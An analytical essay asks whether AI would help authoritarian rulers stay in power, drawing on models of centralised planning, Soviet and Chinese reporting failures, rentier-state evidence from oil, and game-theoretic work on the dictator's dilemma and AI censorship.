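The parties first choose whether each manager owns her own café (decentralisation) or headquarters owns them all (centralisation). Everyone then makes investments that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they share what they have produced according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. Managers can work with one another only through headquarters. Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could earn if she fell out with headquarters. If she owns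 the café, her knowledge of the neighbourhood would still be worth something to her after a falling-out, so she has more reason to acquire it.

The main result uses four symbols:

- *N* is the number of local managers, each with one asset.
- *K* is the number of those assets that headquarters can process when it makes its decisions, from 0 to *N*.
- λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort. Only assets that headquarters can process get this gain.
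- α, between 0 and 1, is the return on a manager's extra effort when she works alone with her asset, as a share of the return when she and headquarters work with it together.

Call that joint return *v*, and suppose it is the same for every manager. In the Shapley value, the pairing of a manager with headquarters has weight Φ = (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)), and a manager on her own has weight 1/2. The return when everyone works together is the same whoever owns the assets, so it drops out of the comparison. Added up over all managers, the remaining incentives to invest are *K*Φλ*v* under central ownership and *N*(Φ*v* + α*v*/2) under local ownership. Central ownership gives the larger total when

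λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5, which means a manager working alone gets half the return she would get with headquarters. If headquarters can process only 10 cafés, joint direction has to multiply the return on her effort by about 15.1 for this condition to favour centralisation. If it can process all 100, a factor of 1.51 is enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for centralisation to be better. It leaves out the extra incentive that headquarters gets from owning everything, so centralisation can still be better when λ is below the threshold.

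Hayek's argument appears in another version of the model, in which each asset is useless without a piece of knowledge that only the local manager can hold. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters no added incentive and weakens the managers' incentives, so local ownership always produces more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes this because it can turn what a manager knows into data that headquarters can own along with the café, and because it raises *K*. A distant executive once did not know which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see such preferences in its till records.

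Their evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told each branch when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the sector has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

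This shows that headquarters can take over decisions that once seemed to require someone on site. But most of this shift happened before modern AI, and a few firms can dominate an industry while leaving their branches a good deal of freedom. In an early test of AI as the decision-maker, the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model made some very bad decisions and failed to turn a profit.

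Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe reasons decisions might stay local. AI systems do worse in rare situations with little data, and some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can travel to headquarters and back. Local decisions may also be better in turbulent times, which weakens the case for relying on a central planner to steer a regime through a crisis.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks they have considered only knowledge that flows to the centre. He points out that in a café chain, much of the hard-won knowledge is about marketing and supply chains and sits at headquarters, while the branches follow a manual. AI could give that knowledge to a café owner, who might then not need the chain. In the model, this would raise α. If α rose from 0.5 to 1 in the example of 100 cafés, the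 threshold with full processing would rise from 1.51 to 2.02. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail where assets depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb's argument holds only if AI spreads widely, as personal computers did. A government could prevent this by keeping the best systems for its own ministries, but it would lose whatever its farmers and shopkeepers could have done with them.

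Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of firms. They seem to me more than quibbles, because the model relies on things a command economy lacks. Managers in the model invest because they expect a share of the surplus, but a factory director whom the ruler can dismiss or arrest can't count on one. A firm also trades at market prices and can measure its success in money, which Shalizi thinks is why planning works inside companies at all.

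### Whether a planner can do without prices

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, object that a planner cannot collect the data he needs because the data don't exist until people trade. A firm doesn't know what it would pay for a lorry until it has to outbid someone else for one. A customer may not know whether she prefers a cheaper coat to a warmer one until she has to choose between them and pay. If nobody makes these choices, there are no records for an AI system to learn from. Boettke and Candela conclude that more computing power does not weaken Mises and Hayek's argument.

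I think this is right about a state that abolishes markets, but planners can keep some of the information. Cottrell and Cockshott would let people buy consumer goods with certificates they earn by working. The planners would raise the price of whatever ran short, then make more of any product whose price was high compared with the labour that went into it. This provides real data about consumers, but much less about machines and materials, for which the scheme counts hours of labour and nobody bids. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, likewise argue that technology has changed what planning can do, and that the Austrian economists have not conclusively settled the question.

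A planned economy can also copy prices from market economies. When the Soviet Union and its allies traded with one another, they based their prices on those of the capitalist world market. AI would make this much easier, since it could follow millions of foreign prices and adjust them to local conditions. But copying only works while other countries have markets, so it would not be possible in a world with no free rivals, where Caplan thought a totalitarian regime would be most secure.

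All of this concerns goods that already exist. Finding new products and methods is harder for a planner, and it depends on how many people are free to experiment.

### False reports and hidden effort

Even if AI could calculate everything and every relevant fact were recorded somewhere, officials might still lie about those facts. Shalizi says there is "no good mathematical way" to deal with people who lie to planners about their resources and capacities. Cottrell and Cockshott, who are much more hopeful about planning, agree that a planned economy needs incentives for people to supply accurate information.

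Soviet planners usually set a factory's target by adding a little to what it had produced the year before. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors and its target is 100. If the manager makes 120, he gets a bonus this year, but his target next year will be at least 120. A single broken machine could then cost him next year's bonus. So he makes 102 and hides that the factory could make more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Managers also asked for more materials than they needed and hoarded the surplus, which made shortages worse for everyone else.

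Managers had little reason to save money either, because they expected the state to rescue a firm that spent more than it earned. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. Quality also suffered, because targets counted quantity. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of the novel *Red Plenty*, a manager did better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the reviewer took the novel's main criticism to be that goods didn't get to where they were needed.

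The worst case of false reporting we know of is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China within a few years. Local officials competed to announce record harvests in 1958, and some moved rice plants from many fields into one to impress inspectors. The government first put that year's grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, almost twice the previous year's 195 million. It cut the figure to 250 million in 1959 and later to about 200 million.

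The state based its share of the grain on the false harvest figures that officials had reported. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, yet the state collected about 67 million, more than in either of the previous two years. It sold some of this back to the countryside and exported about four million tonnes. When villagers said they had no grain, Mao and other leaders suspected them of hiding it. Most estimates of deaths in the famine range from 15 million to 45 million.

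Sensors and AI auditors would have helped a good deal with the harvest figures. Satellites can estimate how much grain is growing in a field, and the readings of an automatic scale at the granary are harder to falsify than an inspector's report. A system that compared the two could have shown in 1958 that the reported grain did not exist, and in 1959 that the peasants weren't hiding it. But Mao would still have had to act on this evidence, and he purged Peng Dehuai for warning him.

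An accurate measure of one thing can also miss damage to another. In 1959 the party chief of the Russian region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state in a single year. He did so by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying animals from other regions. A sensor at the slaughterhouse would have shown that he met the target. The following year deliveries collapsed, and he killed himself. An AI auditor would have caught him if someone had set it to count the living cows as well.

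People also tamper with sensors. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to make the air look cleaner, but they were caught and jailed. An AI system could look for readings that don't fit the weather or the traffic, and it would be difficult to tamper with thousands of instruments without leaving a pattern. The system would be worse at detecting tampering if it had learned what was normal from years of records that officials had already falsified.

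AI auditors would do less about the ratchet effect. They could inspect the machines and find that the factory can make 120 tractors, so the manager could no longer hide that capacity. But he hid it because he expected the planners to raise his target once they knew about it, and auditors would make it easier for them to do so. He would then have even less reason to look for a way to make 130. To change this, the ruler would have to promise to leave targets alone for several years and keep that promise, which no court could force him to do.

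Soft budgets are even less of an information problem. Governments often know which factories lose money, but keep them open because other factories depend on them, their directors have powerful friends, or thousands of people would lose their jobs. In the late 1990s China closed or sold many state firms, eliminating tens of millions of jobs. Its leaders could do this without advanced AI because they had decided to accept the unemployment.

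The most complete remedy for these problems would be to replace the managers, and perhaps the workers, with machines that have no bonuses to protect. This would require transformative AI, and it would change both the ruler's economic plans and how much he depends on his people.

### What planning failure does to a regime

Bad planning has rarely been enough to bring down a regime, because a ruler can survive it as long as he feeds his soldiers and officials. China's communists stayed in power through a famine that killed more people than most wars, and North Korea's Kim family survived one in the 1990s. In both countries, hunger fell mainly on people who could not threaten the government. North Korea gave priority to the army and the capital, and China took grain from villages to feed its cities.

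Planning failures are more dangerous to a regime when they affect workers who can organise. Poland's government kept food prices well below cost, and when it suddenly raised them in December 1970, shipyard workers went on strike, troops killed dozens of people, and the party replaced its leader. Another price rise in 1980 set off the strikes that produced the trade union Solidarity, which negotiated the end of communist rule in 1989. The regime had still lasted more than 40 years. Its planners knew without a computer that meat was too cheap, but they kept the price low because they were afraid of what would happen if they raised it.

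A poor economy can also threaten a regime indirectly, by leaving it weak in war or giving its leaders a reason to try reform. In the hypothetical regime from earlier, with a total hazard of 5% a year, defeat in war and reform from above each account for one percentage point. If excellent AI planning halved the risk of reform and cut the risk of defeat by a quarter, the total would fall to 4.25%, and the regime's expected life would rise from 20 years to about 23.5. These numbers are invented, but planning would have to affect coups or revolts too before it made a large difference.

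Most authoritarian governments today, including China's, use markets that they tax or partly own, rather than Soviet-style planning. If such a government handed its economy to an AI planner, the planner would have to do better than those markets just to leave the regime as secure as it was before. The planner could also make the same mistake everywhere at once. A firm that misjudges the harvest loses its own money, but in 1959 the Chinese state relied on a mistaken belief about grain when it decided how much to take from villages across the country.

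## Whether control of production frees a regime from its people

A planned economy may produce less than a market economy and still help its ruler stay in power. If the state owns the farms, factories and housing, people depend on it for their living and can lose their job or home for dissent. But the ruler also needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. AI could remove much of that need while leaving people as dependent on the ruler as before.

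### What people risk by dissenting

In the 1930s Leon Trotsky, whom Stalin had expelled from the Soviet Union, wrote that opposition means slow starvation in a country where the state is the only employer. Later communist governments usually imposed milder penalties. After a few hundred Czechoslovaks signed Charter 77, a petition asking their government to respect human rights, the state dismissed many of them from their jobs and kept some of their children out of university. Philosophers and journalists went to work stoking boilers and washing windows because no employer outside the state could hire them.

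The state loses output when it imposes these penalties, since a dismissed engineer no longer designs bridges. In an economy run by machines, most people would live on whatever allowance the machines' owner gave them. If the state owned the machines, it could cut off a dissident's allowance without losing any output.

But when a state provides everything, people blame it for whatever goes wrong. In communist Poland, the state employed most workers, so a rise in the price of meat could turn them all against the government at once.

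In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) reports that about half of all autocracies, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal, became more repressive after opening their economies. Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek expected a dictator who sells state firms and opens markets to find his people harder to control, as he should if dependence keeps people obedient. Kaire attributes the repression to the party officials and officers around the leader, who fear that a new business class will push them aside. If they are strong enough to stage a coup, the leader has to reassure them, and one way is to attack the opposition. Mexico's presidents turned on opponents they had tolerated for years, to compensate party insiders for accepting the reforms.

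More repression doesn't necessarily keep a regime in power longer. Mexico's ruling party lost the 2000 presidential election less than 20 years after it began selling off state firms, while China's ruling party opened the economy and is still in power. But Kaire's finding shows that a dictator can give up much of his economic control without becoming less repressive.

### What rulers need from people

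*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people's interests largely because they need people to function. It follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought states became more responsive because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. Even autocrats had to educate their people to compete economically. Kulveit and colleagues believe this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

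*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) takes up a bargaining argument that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made in 2000. They argued that European elites shared wealth and power with ordinary people because the alternative was riots, strikes and perhaps revolution. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 units of income and the poor majority gets 50. If the poor revolt, they win, but the fighting destroys 30 units and they share the remaining 70. They would gain 20 by revolting, so the elite has to offer them at least 20 more to keep the peace.

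The elite could take the 20 back once the crowds had gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson thought elites extended the vote instead of just handing out money because voters could enforce the promise later. A dictator who wants to keep all his power can't make his promises credible this way.

Mises, the critic of planning, made the much stronger claim that a dictator has to follow public opinion just as an elected politician does, because people will overthrow him if he doesn't. *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (Caplan, 2008) reconstructs the argument from Mises's books. Mises thought the larger side wins a civil war in the long run, so democracy and dictatorship lead to the same policies, and democracy merely gets there with less bloodshed. His example was Lenin, who wanted collective farms but let the peasants divide up the land because he could not hold power against them.

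Mises published that analysis in 1927. A year later Stalin began to collectivise agriculture, and by 1933 private farming had almost disappeared and millions of people had died. Caplan thinks Mises went wrong by assuming that people who want a new government will fight for one. The economist Gordon Tullock had pointed out that one more rebel might raise the chance of success from 0.53278 to 0.53279, an increase of one in 100,000. If joining carried a 1% risk of death, a selfish person would join only if he valued victory at least 1,000 times as much as his own life.

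Even people who were sure a revolution would succeed might put up with a lot from their ruler. Caplan imagines a revolution in which each citizen has a 10% chance of dying. Most people would rebel only if they thought the ruler's policies were worse than that risk, which leaves the ruler plenty of room to do as he likes.

Not everyone is as selfish as Tullock's argument assumes. About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, even though many of them expected the East German police to shoot. The police let them pass, which fits another of Tullock's claims, that revolutions don't happen while a ruler has loyal troops and is willing to use them.

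Caplan agrees with Mises that dictators' policies are often popular, but suggests other reasons. Dictators usually share the prejudices of the country they grew up in, and people tend to approve of whatever they are used to. East Germans, for instance, were more hostile to markets after reunification than West Germans with similar incomes. The economist Mancur Olson proposed a further reason: a ruler who expects to stay for decades resembles a majority shareholder, because he gets richer as his people do.

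If Caplan is right, AI would remove a constraint on dictators that was already fairly weak. But Olson's mechanism depends on the people producing the wealth, so it would fail if machines did. Habit and shared prejudice would still operate, and they tend to make a regime more secure.

### When machines do the work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the claim that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. They accept that Enlightenment ideas and greater wealth also made governments kinder, but they expect incentives to outweigh these influences in the long run. One of their historical examples is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers had the best weapons and held power. Iron could arm whole infantries, and power then spread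 more widely.

Their next premise is that AI will replace most human labour. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and that consumers do about 70% of the spending. If machines did the work, that income would go to whoever owned them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that it would become increasingly difficult for anyone else to regain influence through hard work. If a regime controlled production, the state would be the main owner, so the ruler would receive the income without having to tax it.

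Until machines have replaced all essential workers, those who remain could be very powerful. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes an economy in which AI does some essential tasks by itself from one in which it does all of them, and suggests that machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work. If an automated economy still needed electricians, a strike by a few thousand of them could shut it down. A ruler could pay them well, but he would still depend on them.

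Drago and Laine then argue that a government with income from AI would stop paying for schools, welfare and fair courts, because these would no longer bring a return. Competition would make this worse, because a state that spent its AI revenue on its people could fall behind one that spent it on more machines. Carvalho also sees no reason for an elite to provide a basic income once it needs neither workers nor their skills. He compares such an elite unfavourably with feudal lords, who could not grow their own food and owed protection to the peasants who grew it.

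The argument so far is mostly about how badly a regime would treat its people, not how long it would last. In the bargaining example, automation by itself makes revolt more tempting. Suppose machines cut the poor majority's income from 50 to 10 while total income stays at 100. A successful revolt would still give them 70, so they would gain 60 by revolting instead of 20, and the elite would have to offer them three times as much.

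The elite can avoid this only if revolt becomes unlikely to succeed. Suppose automated police and weapons cut the chance of success to 10%, and failed rebels get nothing. Revolt is then worth 7 on average, less than the 10 that people already have, so the elite doesn't need to offer them anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work of soldiers and police, and describe a state that can stop unrest before it builds up. If the ruler still needed human soldiers, replacing only the workers might leave him less safe than before.

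### The evidence from oil

No government yet gets most of its income from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* calls the technology's economic effects disappointing so far, apart from narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

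Oil money does not always lead a regime to neglect its people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average |
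|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to do so, includes Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. These figures make that very hard to believe. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear revolt, and Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. When he died in 2020, his cousin succeeded him without a fight. Qaboos looked after his people and the other ruler mostly did not, but both stayed in power for decades.

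Studies of many countries disagree about whether oil itself keeps autocrats in power. Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2009) objects that much of this research compares countries over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain both its autocracy and its reliance on oil.

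Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and examined what happened within each country as its reliance on natural resources rose or fell. Greater reliance was not associated with damage to democracy or with less complete transitions away from authoritarian rule. Their 2007 draft also reports no link with the persistence of authoritarianism.

Comparing a country with its own past solves one problem, but it can miss oil's effect on whether the country becomes a democracy. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it found oil and still is, so its history shows no change, even if it would have become a democracy without the oil. Haber and Menaldo try to deal with this by specifying what would have happened to a country without its resources, but nobody can observe that directly.

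In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) split the same data by period. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse after about 1980. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. If that explains the difference, oil does little for a ruler until he controls the money from it.

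The same may be true of AI. Carvalho expects a few companies in the United States and China to dominate the industry, and thinks they could use tax havens to keep their profits away from other governments. Most authoritarian regimes would then be customers of AI companies, in a position more like an oil state's before 1970 than Saudi Arabia's today.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway is the best-known exception. This suggests that income from a resource, and perhaps from AI, does more to preserve a country's existing democracy or autocracy than to determine which of the two it has.

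Some oil-rich regimes have still been overthrown. Officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969, ten years after the country's first big oil discovery, and an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003. The Shah of Iran's government depended on oil revenue, but it still needed people to pump the oil. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to less than two million, which helped to bring down the Shah.

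### Where AI differs from oil

Fully automated production would remove the weakness that the Iranian strikers exploited. Drago and Laine expect AI to affect rulers more strongly than oil does, both because machines could replace the guards whom oil money can only pay and because AI keeps improving while oil runs out.

AI would also free a ruler from dependence on foreign buyers. Oil states need those buyers, and they can't fully control the price they get. A state with enough machines could make its own food and weapons and sell very little. But a government that relied on selling AI services could see their price fall quickly. Carvalho points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a sign that capable systems may become cheap enough for many suppliers to offer them. Still, a regime can survive a fall in income. Venezuela's economy collapsed after oil prices fell in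 2014, but Nicolás Maduro stayed in power until an American raid removed him in January 2026.

A machine economy would make the ruler depend on new suppliers. Oil is under his own territory, but most of the chips he needs come from abroad. Carvalho wrote in early 2025 that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that only one company, in the Netherlands, made the equipment for printing them. Chips last for years, so an embargo would not stop the machines at once, but it would slowly weaken a regime that could not make its own. Data centres also need huge amounts of electricity, so power stations and power lines would be obvious targets in a war or an uprising.

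### Unemployment, handouts and data centres

Mass unemployment could make people angry enough to revolt before the ruler's machines were ready to stop them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone provoke serious conflict. His view has some historical support, since Carvalho notes that industrialisation brought political upheaval and that governments built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. But industrial workers could strike, and many lived in countries where they could organise openly.

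A ruler's safety depends on how often people revolt and how often they succeed. The hypothetical regime had a 5% chance of falling each year, and revolt accounted for one percentage point of that. Suppose a serious uprising has a 5% chance of occurring each year and one in five succeeds. If unemployment tripled the chance of an uprising to 15%, and AI cut the success rate to one in 20, the yearly risk from revolt would fall from 1% to 0.75%. The total risk would fall to 4.75%, and the regime's expected life would rise from 20 years to only about 21.

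A rich regime has the easier option of paying people. During the Arab Spring in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in housing, pay rises and other benefits, and his monarchy survived. Drago and Laine argue that the threat of revolt won't protect people for long, because a ruler can return to repression later and AI will help him detect any real danger. That should worry his subjects, but it makes the regime more durable, because he needs to pay them only while he fears a revolt.

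The ruler also has a selfish reason to keep paying, which Drago and Laine, and also Carvalho, underrate. People without jobs have much more to lose by rebelling if they receive an allowance that the state can take away. If machines made food and housing cheap, a ruler could keep everyone fairly comfortable at little cost. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of their scenario "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off but lose their influence. Such a regime would probably last longer than one that let its people starve.

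Whoever runs the data centres might gain the leverage that workers had lost. Carvalho imagines AI companies withdrawing their systems in the equivalent of a national strike, or quietly giving worse service to people they dislike. As income tax revenue fell, a government would also have to bargain with them over its funding. Rich families might use their factories to make robots for their own households and estates, which would leave few sales or wages to tax. Bullock, Hammond and Krier also warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that AI could either create a despotic state or strengthen private groups until the state can no longer govern.

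An authoritarian ruler can fight back in ways an elected government usually can't. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market launch of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, days after he had criticised them in public. Kaire describes how Xi Jinping has since put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology, while the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects that these firms are producing a new elite that owes its success to Xi and could help Xi against older party factions, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how far this has gone. Because this elite would depend on Xi, it might not be loyal to whoever succeeds him.

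## Whether AI tells a ruler what people really think

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu gave a speech in Bucharest condemning unrest in the city of Timişoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and in 1968 tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square. This time they jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. His secret police had informers all over the country, yet Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, use him as their example of a ruler who didn't know how unpopular he was.

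A ruler whose machines did all the work would still want to avoid Ceauşescu's mistake. Whether AI could help depends on how widespread hatred of a government can go unnoticed, both by the government and by the people who share it.

### Why 1989 came as a surprise

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for saying in public what one does not believe in private, for fear of punishment. Nearly everyone in a police state does it, so each unhappy person sees neighbours who seem loyal and concludes that she is more or less alone. Kuran used this to explain why the revolts of 1989 surprised dissidents and foreign experts as well as the rulers.

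In his account, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before she will join. Imagine ten people who all dislike the government and whose thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, and everyone else stays home because nobody is willing to be second. Then the police insult one of the two people with a threshold of 2, and her threshold drops to 1. She joins the lone protester, which is enough to bring out the other person with a threshold of 2, and each new protester brings out the next until all ten are protesting.

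If everyone had answered honestly, an opinion poll would have given the same result the day before the insult and the day after, since all ten disliked the government on both days. To predict the revolt, the ruler would have needed to know people's thresholds, and people may not know their own until there is a crowd outside. With AI that could read everyone's opinions, he would therefore have known that a revolt was a danger, but probably not which week it would start. Knowing that much would still have been very useful to Ceauşescu, who could have cancelled the rally.

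### Wintrobe's dilemma

Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, described the ruler's side of the problem in 1998, known as the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a dictator, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

Gehlbach and colleagues accept that fear hides discontent, but they don't conclude that repression makes a ruler less secure. The police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt before it spreads. The researchers weigh these two effects in a model where neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular.

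1. Both sides start with the same belief, *p*, that the ruler is popular.
2. Both see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. A popular ruler always gets a show of support. An unpopular one gets it with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive.
3. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. If he does, he is certain to survive, but he pays a cost. The cost is lower in a more repressive regime, which already has the men on its payroll.
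4. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, which costs it *k*. (Power itself is worth 1 to either side.) A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If the crowd doesn't cheer, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. If it does cheer, both sides revise their belief that he is popular to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The opposition challenges an unprotected ruler when the remaining chance that he is unpopular is greater than *k*. If *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.3, the opposition holds back only when it believes the chance that he is popular is at least 0.7, which requires *q* to be no more than 0.286. In a regime that mild, most cheering is sincere, and the ruler doesn't need to deploy his troops.

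Suppose the regime is harsher, with *q* = 0.5. After a show of support, the probability that the ruler is popular is only 0.57, so the opposition will challenge him if he is unprotected. He can mobilise, which is unnecessary if he is popular, or gamble by doing nothing and survive with probability 0.57. Gambling is better for him if mobilising would cost more than 0.43 of the value of power. A ruler who gambles loses power 30% of the time overall, because that is the probability that he is unpopular and the crowd cheers anyway (0.6 × 0.5).

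In a still harsher regime, nobody believes the cheering, and mobilising security forces is cheap, so the ruler always mobilises them and always survives. In this model, only moderately repressive regimes fall. Wintrobe was right that repression leaves a ruler ignorant of public opinion, but a ruler with enough cheap force can survive without knowing it. If AI made guards and patrols much cheaper, it could protect him even if it gave him no information about what people think.

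The model assumes that mobilised forces always obey, which makes this look easier than it is. In August 1991, the Soviet coup plotters found that their forces did not always obey. The model also treats the opposition as a single person who doesn't have to consider whether others will join, so it leaves out Kuran's thresholds.

A ruler can also lower his risk of losing power by partly rigging elections. Under the best design for him, he always wins if he is popular, and if he is unpopular he steals the election as often as he can while a win still deters the opposition from challenging him. In the example, a ruler whom the crowd has cheered can steal the election 57% of the time if he is unpopular, which cuts his overall risk of losing power from 30% to about 13%. Such elections can also lead a ruler to choose more repression than he otherwise would if building a repressive apparatus is neither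 very easy nor very hard, but he may choose less if it is easy.

### When only the ruler knows

A system that reads private messages would inform the ruler but not the opposition. The main model of Gehlbach and colleagues doesn't cover this case, but their assumptions are enough to work it out. This example keeps the same numbers and assumes that the burden of mobilising is half the value of power and that the ruler learns from AI for certain whether he is popular.

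A popular ruler never mobilises troops, since a challenge to him would fail. Unpopular rulers can't settle on either always mobilising or never mobilising. If they always did, the opposition would treat idle troops as proof of popularity and stay at home, so an unpopular ruler could avoid the expense of mobilising. If they never did, the opposition would challenge them.

So both sides have to be unpredictable. After a show of support, the unpopular ruler bluffs by staying idle 57% of the time. The opposition then puts the probability that an idle ruler is popular at exactly 0.7, which makes it indifferent between challenging him and holding back. It challenges half the time, which makes the unpopular ruler indifferent between bluffing and mobilising. His overall risk of losing power is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.57 × 0.5, or about 9%, so knowing the truth has cut the risk by more than two-thirds.

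The result is different if mobilising is cheap.

| | Mobilising costs 0.5 | Mobilising costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the ruler is popular | 30% | 0% |
| Only the ruler knows | 9% | 3% |

*Chance that the ruler loses power, with* p *= 0.4,* k *= 0.3 and* q *= 0.5.*

When mobilising costs only 0.2, the ignorant ruler always calls out his troops after a show of support, and he never falls. The informed ruler sometimes risks leaving them in barracks, and occasionally he is overthrown. He is better off on average because he spends less on repression, but his regime is slightly less durable.

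A real ruler can also use the information to remove the grievance. If he learns that people are angry about bread prices or a corrupt mayor, he can lower the price or sack the mayor before anyone has to decide whether to challenge him. Helping him do this is probably the most valuable thing AI could do for him, but the model doesn't allow for it.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell notes that authoritarian governments already try to learn what the public thinks without letting the public find out. He says they run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems. The secrecy makes sense if Kuran is right, because if most people hated the government, they would learn from a published poll that they were not alone.

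*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach and Luo 2022), an earlier paper by two of the same modellers, finds, however, that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship he wants. Rulers usually can't do this, but they can make up for much of the lost information by adding propaganda. AI that tailored penalties to each person might bring a ruler closer to that degree of control, provided it could predict how each person would react.

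### What fear does to the data

The discussion so far has assumed that the ruler's AI has accurate information about what people think. A real system would have to infer this from what people write and do, and people who are afraid are careful about what they write. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents said they censored themselves at least to some degree. Some wanted to avoid having their posts deleted, and others feared being summoned by the police.

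The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how repression affects the AI systems that censor posts. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. This let him approximate the methods of real censors. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises.

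People who expect punishment avoid saying the most dangerous things, so the training data for a censor's model contain few such statements. In a crisis people start saying them, and the model has to classify language that was rare in its training data. In Yang's simulations, training the model on more posts from the same frightened population made almost no difference.

If a filter catches 90% of dangerous posts in quiet times but only 80% in a crisis, the share that gets through doubles from 10% to 20%, at a time when people are also writing far more of them. A government might cope with this if it had kept enough human censors rather than dismissing them.

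Yang's experiment is about recognising forbidden speech, which is not quite the same as knowing what people think. A censor's model can miss a new joke about the leader even when the government knows that people are angry. The experiment also relies on the idea that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis, as Yang puts it in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). One of Farrell's readers disputed this, and Kuran's theory gives the objection some support, because once a revolt looks likely to succeed, people who were content with the old government have a reason to pretend they always hated it.

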